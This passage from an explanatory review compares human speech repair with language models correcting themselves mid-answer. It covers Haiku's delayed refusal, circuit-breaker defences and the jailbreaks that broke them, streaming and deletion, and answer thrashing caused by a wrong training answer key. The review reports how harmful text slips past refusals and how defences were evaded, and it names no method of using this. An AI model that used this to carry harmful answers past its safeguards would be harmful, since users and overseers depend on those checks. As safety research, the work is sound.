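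If every answer passed through the first two points, about 67% (0.95 × 0.70) would continue past both, and a third would turn back before the sentence ended. This figure is rough because Haiku could also have worded the answer differently. Slight changes to the request made refusal highly likely at the first point, so the percentages describe this one prompt, not Haiku in general.

The 30% figure also shows that Haiku did not always need a new sentence to refuse. At that point, it could still grammatically complete the phrase it had begun and add that it would not provide the details. Once it had given one detail, the natural way to continue the sentence was to give more.

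### What the new sentence changed

After the full stop, features that mark a new sentence and features for harmful requests together made "However" likely. Some refusal features made "However" less likely and favoured a blunter refusal beginning with "I". The researchers then set the new-sentence features to zero in two versions of the same test, which differed in how they treated attention, the mechanism by which a model uses information from earlier tokens to compute the next one.

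| Attention | What Haiku did without the new-sentence features |
|---|---|
| Held fixed at its original pattern | Mostly dropped "However" and refused directly |
| Free to change | Continued the harmful answer |

Removing the new-sentence features eliminated Haiku's refusal only when its attention could also change, so that it drew on different earlier words. When attention was held fixed, Haiku drew on the same earlier words and still had what it needed to refuse, so only the wording changed. The features therefore seem to matter mainly through their effect on attention. They may direct it towards the words that reveal the harm, but the experiment does not identify those words.

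The graphs cannot settle this, because they take the attention pattern as given and trace only the information that flows through it. They also show which features contributed to a token but not why other features stayed inactive. They therefore don't explain why the refusal features responded so weakly when Haiku first wrote the subject's name.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later filled part of this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. An attention score determines how much one token draws on another, and their method splits that score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each token. They used it to explain, for example, how Haiku finds the right option in a multiple-choice question. They did not revisit the refusal, and the method does not yet automatically identify what keeps attention away from a token.

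Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, states that many features "pressure" the model to finish a sentence coherently, even when it detects that it should refuse. The technical paper is more cautious, describing its probabilities only as "broadly consistent" with such an account. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. Their study shows that a model can postpone a refusal to finish a sentence, but not how often models do so.

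### When a refusal carries itself forward

The opening of a sentence can also keep a model refusing. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), published the following month, describes a version of the harmful request that Haiku refused from the first word. The graph for this refusal contained features for the dangerous subject but none specific to the harmful purpose, which suggested that Haiku would refuse even if the purpose were harmless.

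They therefore changed the request to ask how to detect the dangerous object. Haiku refused again and wrote that it did not give advice about creating such things, although the user had not asked for that. It answered the same harmless question when it was worded plainly.

The researchers traced the false description to the opening words, "I do not provide". Such a sentence has to name something Haiku refuses to do, and creating the object is an obvious candidate. When they suppressed the features for refusing, Haiku finished the sentence with an accurate description of the question. When they instead suppressed the features for naming the object, Haiku ended the sentence with a different activity that it does refuse to help with.

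In this case Haiku did not correct the false description when it began a new sentence, but instead recommended contacting the police. So a new sentence gives a model an opportunity to change its answer, but something else has to make the change likely. The features for harmful requests did so in the harmful answer, while nothing comparable seems to have detected the error in the mistaken refusal.

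The researchers could not tell from the graphs why Haiku refused in the first place, because most of the influence came from parts of the model that the substitute does not capture. They speculate that the request resembled attacks Haiku had learned to refuse in training, but found no direct evidence of this. They ask readers to treat the results like preliminary findings shared by a colleague at a lab meeting.

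The two cases suggest that the first few words strongly influence everything up to the next full stop, whether they start a harmful answer or a refusal. Safety training acts mainly on those first words, so it does less to stop a harmful answer once the model has written them.

### Sentence ends and phrase ends

Levelt's speakers also tended to stop at grammatical boundaries. He attributed this to speakers noticing trouble more often at the end of a phrase, rather than noticing it earlier and finishing the phrase before they stop.

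Haiku's behaviour fits the explanation that Levelt rejected, that speakers notice a problem but wait for a boundary before stopping. Researchers looked inside the model and found that it represented the harmful purpose of the request well before it finished the sentence. But the attention experiment leaves some room for the explanation he preferred, that speakers detect problems better at boundaries. If new-sentence features direct attention to the evidence of harm, a model also checks its text more effectively at sentence boundaries.

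Speakers who delay stopping seem to be a closer match, since some apparently keep talking until a correction is ready. Haiku did not have to wait for one, though, because it already had a small chance of refusing just after it restated the request and a larger chance slightly later. The change after that was in how well a refusal fitted the words before it.

Speakers and language models differ in what they must do to stop. A speaker has to halt a movement that is already under way, which takes about 150 milliseconds in Hartsuiker and Kolk's model. A language model has no such movement to halt, and after any token, the next can be anything in its vocabulary. Its whole delay in stopping comes from the probabilities, which favour a continuation that fits the sentence.

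Speech shows a similar pattern. When speakers stopped inside the faulty word or directly after it, 74% of the cutoffs came at the end of the word. Levelt reasoned that random stopping would put only one in every four or five there, since the words averaged four or five sounds. He considered a mechanical explanation, that a word once started runs to its end because speakers have little control over the last stages of speech. He rejected it because speakers can break off at very odd places within a word, and he kept to his view that they finish correct words for the listener's sake.

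Haiku's tendency to finish sentences might come indirectly from a similar source. People who write for readers usually complete their sentences, and a model trained on their text learns to do the same. None of the Haiku experiments tested this explanation.

A phrase in Levelt's recordings, such as "to the yellow dot", also takes only about a second to say, so finishing it barely inconveniences the listener. A written sentence can run to dozens of words, and a model that waits until the end to stop may output much of the harmful content first.

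### An illustration of stopping at sentence ends

A simple calculation shows how much the chance of stopping at each sentence end matters. Suppose a harmful answer needs m sentences, and the model can stop only between sentences, each time with probability h. It has m − 1 opportunities to stop before the answer is complete, so

probability of completing the answer = (1 − h)^(m − 1)

If h = 0.3, the model completes 0.7⁴, or 24%, of five-sentence answers. If h = 0.05, it completes 81%. These values of h resemble the percentages from the Haiku case, but those applied at points within one sentence, and nobody has measured h for Haiku.

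The formula assumes that h stays the same throughout an answer and from one answer to the next. The table below shows what happens to the five-sentence answer without that assumption. All the values are invented.

| Chance of stopping at the four sentence ends | Answers completed |
|---|---|
| 30% each time | 24% |
| 30%, 15%, 7.5%, 3.75% | 53% |
| 5% each time | 81% |
| 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% | 41% |
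| 60% each time for half of the answers, never for the other half | 51% |

A model might become less likely to stop as a harmful answer grows, because the harmful text already written makes more of it likely. But stopping could also become more likely, since each sentence makes the harm easier to recognise. Any-Depth Alignment reports that a very short harmful opening prevented most refusals in many models, which suggests that the chance of stopping is low from early on.

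The last row of the table starts with the same 30% average chance of stopping as the first, but the model completes about twice as many answers. After the first sentence end, most of the remaining answers are ones it will never stop, which correspond to harmful answers that the model treats as acceptable. More chances to stop don't affect these answers, so an average stopping rate measured at one point in many answers can make a model look safer than it is.

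A constant h also leaves out the points within a sentence where a model can change course, such as the one where Haiku did so 30% of the time. It also means that an answer counts as harmless until it is complete. But if the first sentence contains the dangerous detail, even a model that always stops at the end of that sentence stops too late.

### Answers that turn bad partway

Haiku's answer started badly and improved. *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) presents a theory of the opposite change, in which a good answer turns bad partway through. The theory simplifies a language model to a single attention head, one of the many units that carry out attention.

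In their model, each piece of text is a vector, or list of numbers. A stands for the prompt, B for good content and D for bad content. The head compares vectors with a dot product, which multiplies them number by number and adds the results. It is largest when both vectors are long and point the same way. The head chooses the next piece of text as follows:

1. It takes the dot product of the latest piece with every piece so far, and gives larger weights to pieces with larger results.
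2. It uses these weights to average all the pieces.
3. It outputs the candidate that has the largest dot product with this average.

If the first output is good, the number of good pieces before the first bad one is

n* = (A·B − A·D) e^(A·B) / [(B·D − B·B) e^(B·B)]

rounded up to a whole number. The top of the fraction is the lead that the prompt gives to good content. The bottom is the amount by which each good piece reduces that lead. In Johnson and Huo's example, these are about 0.196 and 0.074. The lead falls to 0.122 after one good piece, 0.048 after two and −0.026 after three, so the fourth piece is bad.

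Good content makes bad content more likely in this example because D, the vector for bad content, is longer than B, the vector for good content, and points in a similar direction. B therefore has a larger dot product with D (0.71) than with itself (0.67). If B's dot product with itself were larger, each good piece would make further good content more likely, and the answer would stay good. Once the answer turns bad, each bad piece makes another more likely, so in this example the answer does not recover.

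Johnson and Huo call the tipping point "hard-wired" from the start of the answer because the formula depends only on the prompt and the model's training. But any turning point in their program's output would be fixed in advance, whatever caused it, because the program always picks the highest-scoring token and so gives the same answer to the same prompt every time. The formula is useful only if it can predict where the turn will come.

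Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, tested this on six small models with 124 to 410 million parameters. They represented good and bad content by averaging the models' internal vectors for six phrases of each kind. The formula correctly predicted whether an answer would turn bad immediately or later in 15 of 16 cases, with two borderline cases left out. But most answers turned bad immediately, so always predicting an immediate turn would have been right in 13 of all 18 cases, compared with 16 for the formula.

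Johnson and Huo located the turn by comparing the same kinds of dot products that the formula uses, so this test is not fully independent of the theory. As a separate check, they had a language model and people classify the generated sentences by meaning. In 16 of the 18 cases, the two methods agreed on whether bad content appeared. Both disagreements involved negation. The vectors for "The Earth is not flat" resemble those for the claim that it is flat, although the sentence is true.

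That weakness is serious for applying the theory to self-correction, because corrections and refusals often name the thing they reject. The method might not distinguish a model's refusal to give dangerous instructions from more of the dangerous answer.

The tests also provide little evidence about models like Haiku, because the small models had no safety training to make them refuse requests, and Johnson and Huo counted off-topic and garbled sentences as bad, as well as harmful ones. For ChatGPT-4o, they rely on a campaign group's finding that 53% of 1,200 responses to risky prompts contained harmful content. They consider the pattern of results compatible with their formula but could not check it against the model's internal vectors or the full conversations.

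Later versions address some of the simplifications. In *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts from good to bad*, Johnson and Huo (2026) found that the difference between the competing dot products grew by a factor of up to 617 between a model's first layer and its second-to-last. They take this as evidence that many layers amplify the effect found in one head, though they acknowledge that their simple theory cannot capture everything about modern models.

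Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, extend the mathematics to any number of layers and add a model with 12 billion parameters. Their rule correctly separated immediate from delayed turns in 19 of 21 cases. They acknowledge the "massive over-simplifications" of the one-head version and say that the new theory still does not cover every way a model can fail.

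The labels in the theory are arbitrary, so its arithmetic could in principle also describe a harmful answer that turns into a refusal. Each harmful piece would then have to add to the case for refusing, as each good piece adds to the case for bad content in the original example. Johnson and Huo's tests measured when bad content first appeared, not whether a model recovered from it. Their formula also has no term for the end of a sentence, although Haiku's chance of refusing depended heavily on how far it was through a sentence.

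## Abandoned utterances and what happens to words already produced

An abandoned utterance is one that the speaker breaks off and never completes. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused partway through a harmful answer, it abandoned the answer without correcting the sentence it had just written, which the user could still read. Levelt's speakers rarely had to abandon an utterance, because they could fix a wrong colour word by replacing it.

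Emanuel Schegloff, a sociologist who studied recordings of everyday talk, listed ten things that speakers do when they repair an utterance partway through. *Self-repair operation* (Mostovaia and Pfeiffer, 2023) summarises the list. The simplest item is replacing, in which the speaker changes some words and keeps the rest. *Same-turn self-repair* (Mostovaia and Pfeiffer, 2023) quotes an example: "he looks aft- well his sister looks after 'er". The speaker replaces "he" with "his sister" but still says that someone looks after her.

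In a fresh start, which Schegloff called aborting, the speaker drops the whole utterance and begins a new one related to it. In *Speech Repairs, Intonational Boundaries and Discourse Markers*, Heeman gives an example from people planning how to move goods by rail. One speaker broke off after "I need to send" and instead asked "how many boxcars can one engine take".

Speakers can also fall silent, or break off and say something unrelated, which Schegloff called sequence-jumping. Suppose someone begins "I heard that your brother", sees the brother walk in, and offers everyone tea. As in a fresh start, the speaker abandons the first utterance, but the offer of tea doesn't do what that utterance was meant to do. A model's refusal falls between a fresh start and a sequence jump, because it addresses the same request as the abandoned answer but doesn't supply what that answer had begun to supply.

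Levelt counted fresh starts in 44% of the repairs that improved the wording and in only 8% of those that fixed an error. In most of the fresh starts that improved the wording, the speaker only added a qualification and then returned to the original words, as in "We start right on the, somewhat right on the paper". Without these cases, speakers switched to a new construction in only 59 of 689 repairs, about 9%. The speakers were describing dots and had little reason to abandon a sentence, so the share may well be higher elsewhere. Schegloff (1979) wrote in *The Relevance of Repair to Syntax-for-Conversation* that speakers in conversation quite often drop one sentence for another.

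### How speakers show which words to discard

Someone who hears a repair has heard both versions and must work out which words to drop. Editing terms give the first clue. "No" and "sorry" mostly signal an error. In Levelt's recordings, the Dutch word for "thus" often introduced a more precise wording but never corrected an error. "Uh" made up 92% of the editing terms when speakers merely hesitated and carried on, but only 19% in fresh starts.

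Two-thirds of the fresh starts had no editing term. Without one, the listener has to rely on the first word of the repair. In "Right to yellow, uh to white", the second "to" matches the first, so the listener can go back to that point and replace everything after it. Levelt found 345 repairs that began with a word from the original utterance, and this strategy would have worked for 328 of them. If the first word matches nothing earlier, even in its part of speech, and no editing term precedes it, the speaker is probably starting afresh.

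Speakers also use intonation to mark corrections. Levelt and Cutler (1983), in *Prosodic marking in speech repair*, analysed more than 400 repairs and looked for corrections that sounded noticeably different from the words they replaced. Speakers marked corrections this way when the original was wrong, rather than just less suitable. They also did so more often when there were few possible alternatives, as with "left" and "right". Written text has no direct equivalent of intonation, so a model has to mark its corrections with words and layout.

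The new words also have to fit the old ones grammatically. Levelt's well-formedness rule tests this by turning the repair into a sentence with "and":

1. Take the original utterance up to the cutoff. If the speaker stopped inside a phrase, complete that phrase.
2. Add "and", followed by the repair.
3. If the result is grammatical, so is the repair. If not, the repair is ungrammatical too.

| Repair | Test sentence | Grammatical? |
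|---|---|---|
| "Did you go right, go left?" | "Did you go right and go left?" | Yes |
| "Did you go right, you go left?" | "Did you go right and you go left?" | No |
| "To the right is a green, a blue node" | "To the right is a green node and a blue node" | Yes |

"Go left" can share the opening "Did you", but "you go left" cannot, because it repeats the "you". The test sentence does not have to mean what the speaker meant, since the speaker is not asking whether the listener went both ways.

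Levelt checked 913 repairs against the rule and found only nine problem cases. In some of these, the speaker stopped mid-sentence and began a completely different one, so he suggested an exception that allows speakers to start a new sentence no matter where they stopped. Van Wijk and Kempen narrowed the rule further. In their experiments, it applied when speakers reformulated a phrase but not when they swapped a single word.

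If Levelt's exception is right, grammar never prevents a speaker from abandoning an utterance. The same should apply to a model, so English grammar did not require Haiku to finish its harmful sentence before refusing.

### How discarded words affect listeners

Listeners sometimes begin to correct an error before the speaker does. In *I See What You Meant to Say*, Lowder and Ferreira (2018) tracked the eye movements of 32 students who heard sentences such as one in which Bill goes somewhere "with his cat, uh I mean his dog". Each student saw four pictures, including a cat and a dog. In some versions Bill was on the couch with a book, where a cat is plausible, and in others he was in the park with a Frisbee, which makes a cat implausible. In half the versions, the speaker also said "uh" just before "cat".

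In the second or so between the start of "cat" and the start of "uh I mean", both cues made listeners look less at the cat and more at the dog, although they had just heard "cat" and the speaker had not yet signalled a mistake. Each cue had this effect whether or not the other was present.

The experiment made anticipation fairly easy. Lowder and Ferreira had told participants that some sentences might contain errors, and every "uh" before a critical word came before an error. The pictures also showed only one likely alternative. A reader who comes across a wrong statement in a model's answer usually has no picture showing the right one.

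People who read faulty sentences without such help often don't correct them. For *SPACER*, Upadhye, Li and Futrell (2025) asked readers to replace any wrong word in 1,056 utterances from recorded conversations. The original speakers had corrected a word in 576 of these utterances, but readers saw only the uncorrected versions. Readers changed a word in about 45% of these trials, though sometimes not the word the speaker had corrected. They also changed a word in 22% of trials where the speaker had made no correction.

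Upadhye and colleagues also found that speakers were less likely to correct an error when readers could easily recover a more predictable word. Explicit correction therefore matters most when an error leaves a plausible sentence, as when a model states a wrong date without hedging.

Even after an explicit repair, the discarded words can affect what happens next. In one of Schegloff's transcripts, a speaker starts to ask "when's your", breaks off, and asks whether the listener has only one course. The listener answers the dropped question instead, with "Monday and Wednesday". In another, Bob apologises to Mark for not inviting him to a party. He says "your", stops, and says "the oversight" instead. Mark starts to say that he didn't feel a certain way, but has to search for the word. Bob supplies "rebuffed", and Mark agrees that he did not feel rebuffed. Mark had responded to a word that Bob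 suppressed before Mark could hear it.

*Disfluencies, Language Comprehension, and Tree Adjoining Grammars* (Ferreira, Lau and Bailey, 2004) reports a similar effect on grammar. When a speaker replaced one verb with another, the first verb still influenced how listeners understood the sentence. For example, "put" needs a destination and "drop" does not, so a listener who hears "put, uh, drop the ball" may still expect a destination. In the paper's model, the listener lays the new structure over the old one, and parts of the old one can remain.

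The rest of an utterance may also depend on the discarded part. Heeman gives the invented example "Peter was ... well ... he was fired". If a program deleted everything before "he", nobody could tell who was fired.

### What a model can do with its own text

Unlike a speaker, a computer program can delete words already produced. It can delete them from the user's screen, from the context (the text from which the model computes its next token), or from both. The table shows four options for an answer that the user is reading as the model writes it.

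| Option | What the user has already seen | What stays in the model's context |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and say nothing more | Everything up to the stop | All of it, if the conversation continues |
| Keep the text and correct it openly | The fault and the correction | Both |
| Keep the faulty step and delete what followed | The faulty step and perhaps a few words after it | The faulty step and any message about it |
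| Delete everything | Whatever appeared before the deletion | Nothing, or all of it if the program only clears the screen |

Removing an error from the context stops it from influencing later tokens. But it also removes the evidence that something went wrong, so the model may make the same error again.

### Stopping without a repair

Circuit breakers are a training method from 2024 that stops harmful answers without replacing them. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They trained models on harmful answers and on ordinary conversations, with a different goal for each:

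- For harmful text, training reduced max(0, cos(h, h′)), where h is the original model's internal activity and h′ is the new model's activity on the same text. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.
- For ordinary text, training reduced the distance between h and h′, so that the model kept its normal behaviour.

After this training, a model that began to produce harmful text lost the internal activity it needed to continue, and its output typically became nonsense. The method could act after a harmful opening because it did not depend on a refusal in the first few words. It cut the average success rate of a range of attacks on two small open models by nearly 90%.

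The closest parallel in speech is a speaker who falls silent mid-sentence. The user sees the start of the answer and then nonsense, with no editing term or explanation. That may be acceptable when the request was plainly malicious, but a user whose harmless question triggered the mechanism by mistake would learn nothing from the output.

Researchers soon found that the protection was weaker than it had seemed. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) took an attack from the original tests that alters the numbers representing the model's input. After they made a few changes to it, it succeeded every time. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li and colleagues had people attack several defences, including this one, during a conversation. Their success rates exceeded 70% against defences where automated attacks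 had succeeded less than 10% of the time. Later methods are also designed to give the user something in place of the abandoned answer. Any-Depth Alignment, for example, ends a harmful answer with a refusal.

### Correcting an opening that the user has read

In *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses*, a small model on a device such as a smartwatch writes the first four to eight words of a response, which appear immediately. The larger model, on a remote server, therefore has to correct any mistake in text that the user can already read. The small model produced four words in 55 milliseconds on a small test computer. Adults read about four words a second, so reading the opening fills one or two seconds of the wait for the server.

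The larger model had to correct the opening in at most 3.7–8.4% of cases, depending on the set-up. This rate would not include bad openings that the larger model continued without correcting. The researchers gave it three ways to recover. It could write "Correction:" followed by a sentence fixing the error, move to the right answer with a short natural phrase, or turn the mistake into a joke.

Fifteen people then compared answers. With eight-word openings, they rated the combined answer and the larger model's answer as equally good in 49% of cases, preferred the combined answer in 28% and the larger model's in 23%. When the opening was wrong, they strongly preferred the natural phrase or the joke to the explicit correction.

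This preference is awkward, because Levelt's speakers marked errors more clearly than poor wording, and listeners use the marking to work out what to discard. The study measured which answers people liked, not what they believed afterwards. If the opening gave the wrong dose of a medicine, a reader might like a smooth change of direction and still remember the wrong number. The researchers recommend the explicit form when accuracy matters most.

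### Keeping the faulty step

Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, built a system that deletes only what comes after an error. It checks a model's mathematics as the model writes:

1. A program picks out each equation as soon as it is complete.
2. It calculates both sides, using sample values for any unknowns. This takes about 25 milliseconds, and the model keeps writing in the meantime.
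3. If the two sides differ, the program interrupts the model and deletes everything after the faulty equation.
4. It adds a message in the model's own voice, beginning "Wait, the line above is not correct". The message gives the two values but not the solution.
5. The model continues from there. The program interrupts at most three times per problem.

The researchers tested three open models on 2,700 problems, with five attempts at each.

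| Model | Correct without checks | Correct with checks | Answers interrupted | Average tokens deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% | 2.1 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% | 15.6 |

The answers became only 6–7% longer. Almost all of the improvement came from answers that contained a step the program could flag as wrong. Accuracy on those answers rose by 10.2 percentage points for the largest model and by 6.4 and 6.0 points for the others, and it did not change reliably on the rest. The overall gain is therefore roughly the share of such answers multiplied by the gain within them. For the largest model, that is 0.53 × 10.2, or about 5.4 points.

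Many of the answers that the program flagged would have been right anyway. When the largest model wrote without interruption, the program flagged a step as wrong in at least 53% of its answers, but only 37.6% of its answers were wrong. So at least 15% of all its answers had a flagged step but were still right. In some of these, the model may have recovered by itself. In others, the program may have wrongly flagged an equation that was not meant to hold for every value.

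For the largest model, about 82% of the gain came from problems it had solved in some but not all of its other attempts. This suggests the interruptions mostly help with slips, where the model can do the mathematics but not reliably. The program checks each equation separately, so it cannot detect when a model has misread the problem and is correctly solving a different one.

This is another borderline case of mid-generation self-correction, because a separate program detects the error. The message works much like an editing term. It indicates that something was wrong and where, which is possible only because the faulty equation is still in the context. Elimelech and colleagues compared the system with uninterrupted answers, not with a version that also deletes the equation, so it is unclear whether keeping the equation helps.

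### Why deletion is incomplete

The last option, deleting everything, would be the cleanest if nobody had read the text, but most chat systems stream their answers, showing each piece of text as soon as the model has written it. By the time a program clears the screen, the user may have read or copied the text, or other software that delivers the answer may have stored every token. Deletion protects the user from an insult or a dangerous instruction only if it happens before the text appears.

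A system can delay displaying text so that the model can withdraw errors before the user sees them. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second and the program always withholds the latest 100. The user waits an extra two seconds at the start, and the model can withdraw any error it detects within 100 tokens. If detection takes 150 tokens, the program has already displayed the first 50. The same limit applies to a model trained to discard its answer with a special reset token, because it may produce that token some time after the error.

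Actions are harder to withdraw than text. Many models now work as agents that run commands, send messages and change files. Lowder and Ferreira imagine two people writing an important email together, one of whom says, "Please hit send, uh, I mean save." The listener will understand the correction, but if they have already pressed "send", it comes too late and the speaker needs to send a second email.

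The same is true when the agent itself has sent the email. Correcting the text doesn't change the message in the recipient's inbox, so the agent has to take a further action, such as sending an apology or reversing a payment, and sometimes no such action exists. Deleting the record can make matters worse, because an agent that can no longer see that it made a payment may not know to reverse it, and may pay again.

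## Corrections that fail, repeat or change nothing

A model can detect a fault, break off in time and still fail to repair it. The replacement may be as bad as the original, as it was in about half of the restarts by the steered Llama model in McKenzie and colleagues' study. The model may also correct the same fault repeatedly, replace something that was right, or write "wait" or "actually" and then continue as before.

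### The seahorse emoji

There is no seahorse emoji, but in 2025 people discovered that ChatGPT could not handle a question about whether one exists. Tangermann's *ChatGPT Goes Completely Haywire* quotes responses in which GPT-5 answered yes, printed a unicorn or a dragon, labelled it the wrong animal and tried again. One user received a response containing hundreds of emoji. Claude Sonnet 4 printed a unicorn and then a wave, rejected both, and ended by stating that the emoji existed but that the model could not display emoji reliably.

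Theia Vogel explained the loop in *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025). Part of the trouble is a false belief, which many people share. Plenty of other sea animals have an emoji, and someone did formally propose a seahorse, which was rejected in 2018. The rest of the explanation concerns how a model turns its internal activity into a token. When Vogel examined the intermediate layers of a Llama model, she found them building up a combination of "seahorse" and "emoji". *Is there a seahorse emoji?* reports a similar explanation by Brian Huang. The loop runs like this:

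1. The model treats the emoji as real and starts a sentence that has to end with it.
2. Its layers build a vector that combines "seahorse" with "emoji". The same recipe works for a horse or a fish.
3. The program compares this vector with the vector for every token in the vocabulary. No token matches a seahorse emoji, so a near neighbour wins, such as a fish or a unicorn.
4. The wrong emoji is now in the prefix. The model reads it and writes that it is wrong.
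5. The model still treats the emoji as real, so it returns to step 2.

The model detects the wrong emoji every time here, but only through the outer loop, after the emoji appears. An inner loop would have little to find before then, because the vector fits the sentence. Only withdrawing the claim that the emoji exists would repair the error, but the model keeps replacing the emoji instead.

Other systems did not get stuck in the loop that year. Google's AI Mode answered Tangermann correctly, and heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* found that Gemini and Meta AI also gave the correct answer. But both of those chatbots also had information about Vogel's post. A newer model may answer correctly because many accounts of the failure are now online, so a correct answer is weak evidence that it could get out of a similar loop over another missing symbol.

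### Answer thrashing

In the seahorse case, the right token did not exist. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a stranger failure, in which the model had the right answer but kept writing a different one. Anthropic saw this in the model's reasoning during training and calls it "answer thrashing".

In the published example, Opus 4.6 was solving for the area of a triangle and reached the equation −½S = −12, which gives S = 24. It repeatedly worked out 24 but wrote 48 each time. It wrote that it kept writing 48 by accident and suggested that a demon had possessed it. In its final answer, it derived S = 24 correctly, then gave the area as 48 on the next line.

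Anthropic attributes the thrashing to a wrong answer key in the training data. The correct answer was 24, but the key said 48, so training had rewarded the model for writing 48. Thrashing often occurred on problems with wrong keys. An attribution graph traced the "48" to a feature that promotes that number and was already active while the model was reading the problem. For the same stage, a second tool, which describes internal activity in words, produced a comment that the standard answer was 48.

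This is nearly the reverse of Burgess and Nozari's model of speech repair, in which the picture keeps supporting the right word after an error. Here the problem statement kept supporting the wrong answer, so another attempt started with the same disadvantage as the last.

A later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, also does this. According to *Answer Thrashing*, a summary of that model's system card, it kept writing 81.0 milliwatts even though it had concluded that the answer was 405 or 810. In another episode, it tried to type one variable name in a program but kept producing another. It usually recovered eventually and finished the task, but occasionally it gave up and returned an empty answer. The behaviour appeared in roughly 0.01% of transcripts, about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6, which implies a rate of around 0.03% for the older model. Anthropic did not see it in ordinary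 pilot use of Opus 4.6 and expects it to be rare outside training.

Anthropic also looked for internal signs of emotion. In Opus 4.6, a feature associated with panic and anxiety was active during thrashing, and a feature associated with frustration was active in some episodes. The frustration feature was also active when the model was merely stuck, for example on an integral where every approach led back to I = I. In Mythos Preview, averaged over 40 episodes, activity linked to words such as "stubborn" and "outraged" rose when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high, and returned to normal when the model recovered. Activity linked to "calm" and "content" did the opposite.

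These signals may partly track the emotion in the text, since the model was writing angry sentences at the time and might show the same activity when writing an angry character in a story. But the text can't fully explain them, because the panic feature was also active in many long stretches of reasoning that expressed no distress. Neither observation settles whether the model feels anything. Anthropic says it is uncertain whether the idea of welfare applies to its models, and treats the finding as a possible concern. When interviewers asked Opus 4.6 about thrashing, it said that a conflict between what it computes and what it is compelled to write could plausibly be a source of bad experience. Anthropic considers such interviews an imperfect way to find out whether a model has such experiences.

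### Why reasoning models loop

A model can also repeat itself without any sign of detecting a problem. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* studies open models that write long chains of reasoning and sometimes get stuck repeating the same text. Looping was common at low temperature, where sampling nearly always picks the most probable token. Larger models looped less, and harder problems caused more loops. Small models trained on a larger model's outputs looped often even when the larger model rarely did, which points to imperfect learning as a cause.

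The researchers then built an artificial task, finding a way through a graph, and identified two mechanisms. In one, which they call risk aversion, the step that makes progress is hard to learn, so the model puts relatively more probability on an easy step that leads back to the same place.

This can trap a model in a loop. Suppose a proof has ten plausible next steps, only one of them right, and the model cannot tell which. It gives each step a probability of 7% and restating what it has already written the remaining 30%. If the program always takes the likeliest option, the model restates, ends up in much the same position, and restates again. If the program picks at random according to the probabilities, the model leaves the loop 70% of the time but takes the right step only 7% of the time.

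That fits the researchers' finding that raising the temperature reduced looping but left the reasoning much longer than necessary, because the model still had not learned the right step. "Wait, let me check that" can follow almost any line of reasoning, so it is a natural candidate for the easy step. In the other mechanism, transformers, the type of network behind these models, tend to make errors that are correlated over time, so they keep choosing the same few actions. This can happen without a hard step.

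Some recent models still produce loops. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition* (2026) had models correct the output of text-recognition software, using 2,465 images. It counted a loop whenever a phrase of two to four words occurred at least three times. On the output of one recognition program, loops appeared in 3.37% of corrections by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 1.42% by Qwen3-VL-8B, and none by Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite or Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers ran the models in different ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a stronger model.

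The extreme cases are much longer. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes one in which Qwen3 14B received a string of odd characters and identified part of it as a marker that programs use to call tools. The model then wrote almost nothing but that marker for more than 14,000 tokens before offering to help with any questions.

### Stuttering as repair

In 1993 Albert Postma and Herman Kolk proposed that repair itself can disrupt human speech. In their covert repair hypothesis of stuttering, they suggested that people who stutter are slow to activate the sounds of a word they are planning. Wrong sounds would still be competing with the right one when the speaker has to select a sound, so the plan would contain more errors than other people's. The inner loop would catch these errors, and the speaker would restart the word.

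The listener hears the interruption but never a wrong sound. If the speaker has not yet said any of the word, the result is a silent block. If the first sound is already out and the error lies later in the syllable, the speaker goes back to the beginning, and the listener hears "c-c-cat". The hypothesis also explains why people often stutter less when they speak slowly, since the speaker then has more time to select the right sound.

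Stuttering resembles answer thrashing in that restarting does not remove whatever caused the error, so the next attempt can fail in the same way. However, the sounds a person repeats in a stutter are usually correct, while the number that Opus 4.6 repeated was wrong. The parallel would be closer if models cancelled faulty tokens before emitting them, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

The hypothesis is hard to test because the errors it depends on are silent. In 2011, Paul Brocklehurst and Martin Corley tried by asking 32 people who stutter and 32 who don't to recite tongue twisters and report their own mistakes. The people who stutter reported more errors, even when they recited silently, as the hypothesis predicts. But those who made more errors in inner speech did not stutter more severely, which is hard to explain if repairing such errors causes stuttering. Nooteboom and Quené's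 timings are also a problem for the hypothesis, since they suggest that covert repairs of sound errors are rare, at least in fluent speakers.

Nada Vasić and Frank Wijnen also attributed stuttering to repair, but they located the fault in the monitor. According to their 2005 "vicious circle" hypothesis, people who stutter check their speech too closely and interrupt plans that were good enough. Each interruption makes the speech less fluent, which gives the monitor a new problem to detect. In their experiments, people who stutter spoke more fluently when a second task took up some of their attention. Other researchers explain stuttering through the timing and control of movement, with no role for repair.

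### Correcting what was right

Vasić and Wijnen's idea has a counterpart in models that revise good answers. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) had a small Qwen model solve maths problems, then ran it again with an added cue to reconsider. This tested revision on request rather than mid-generation self-correction. Over 320,000 pairs of attempts, the second attempt turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones, and accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%.

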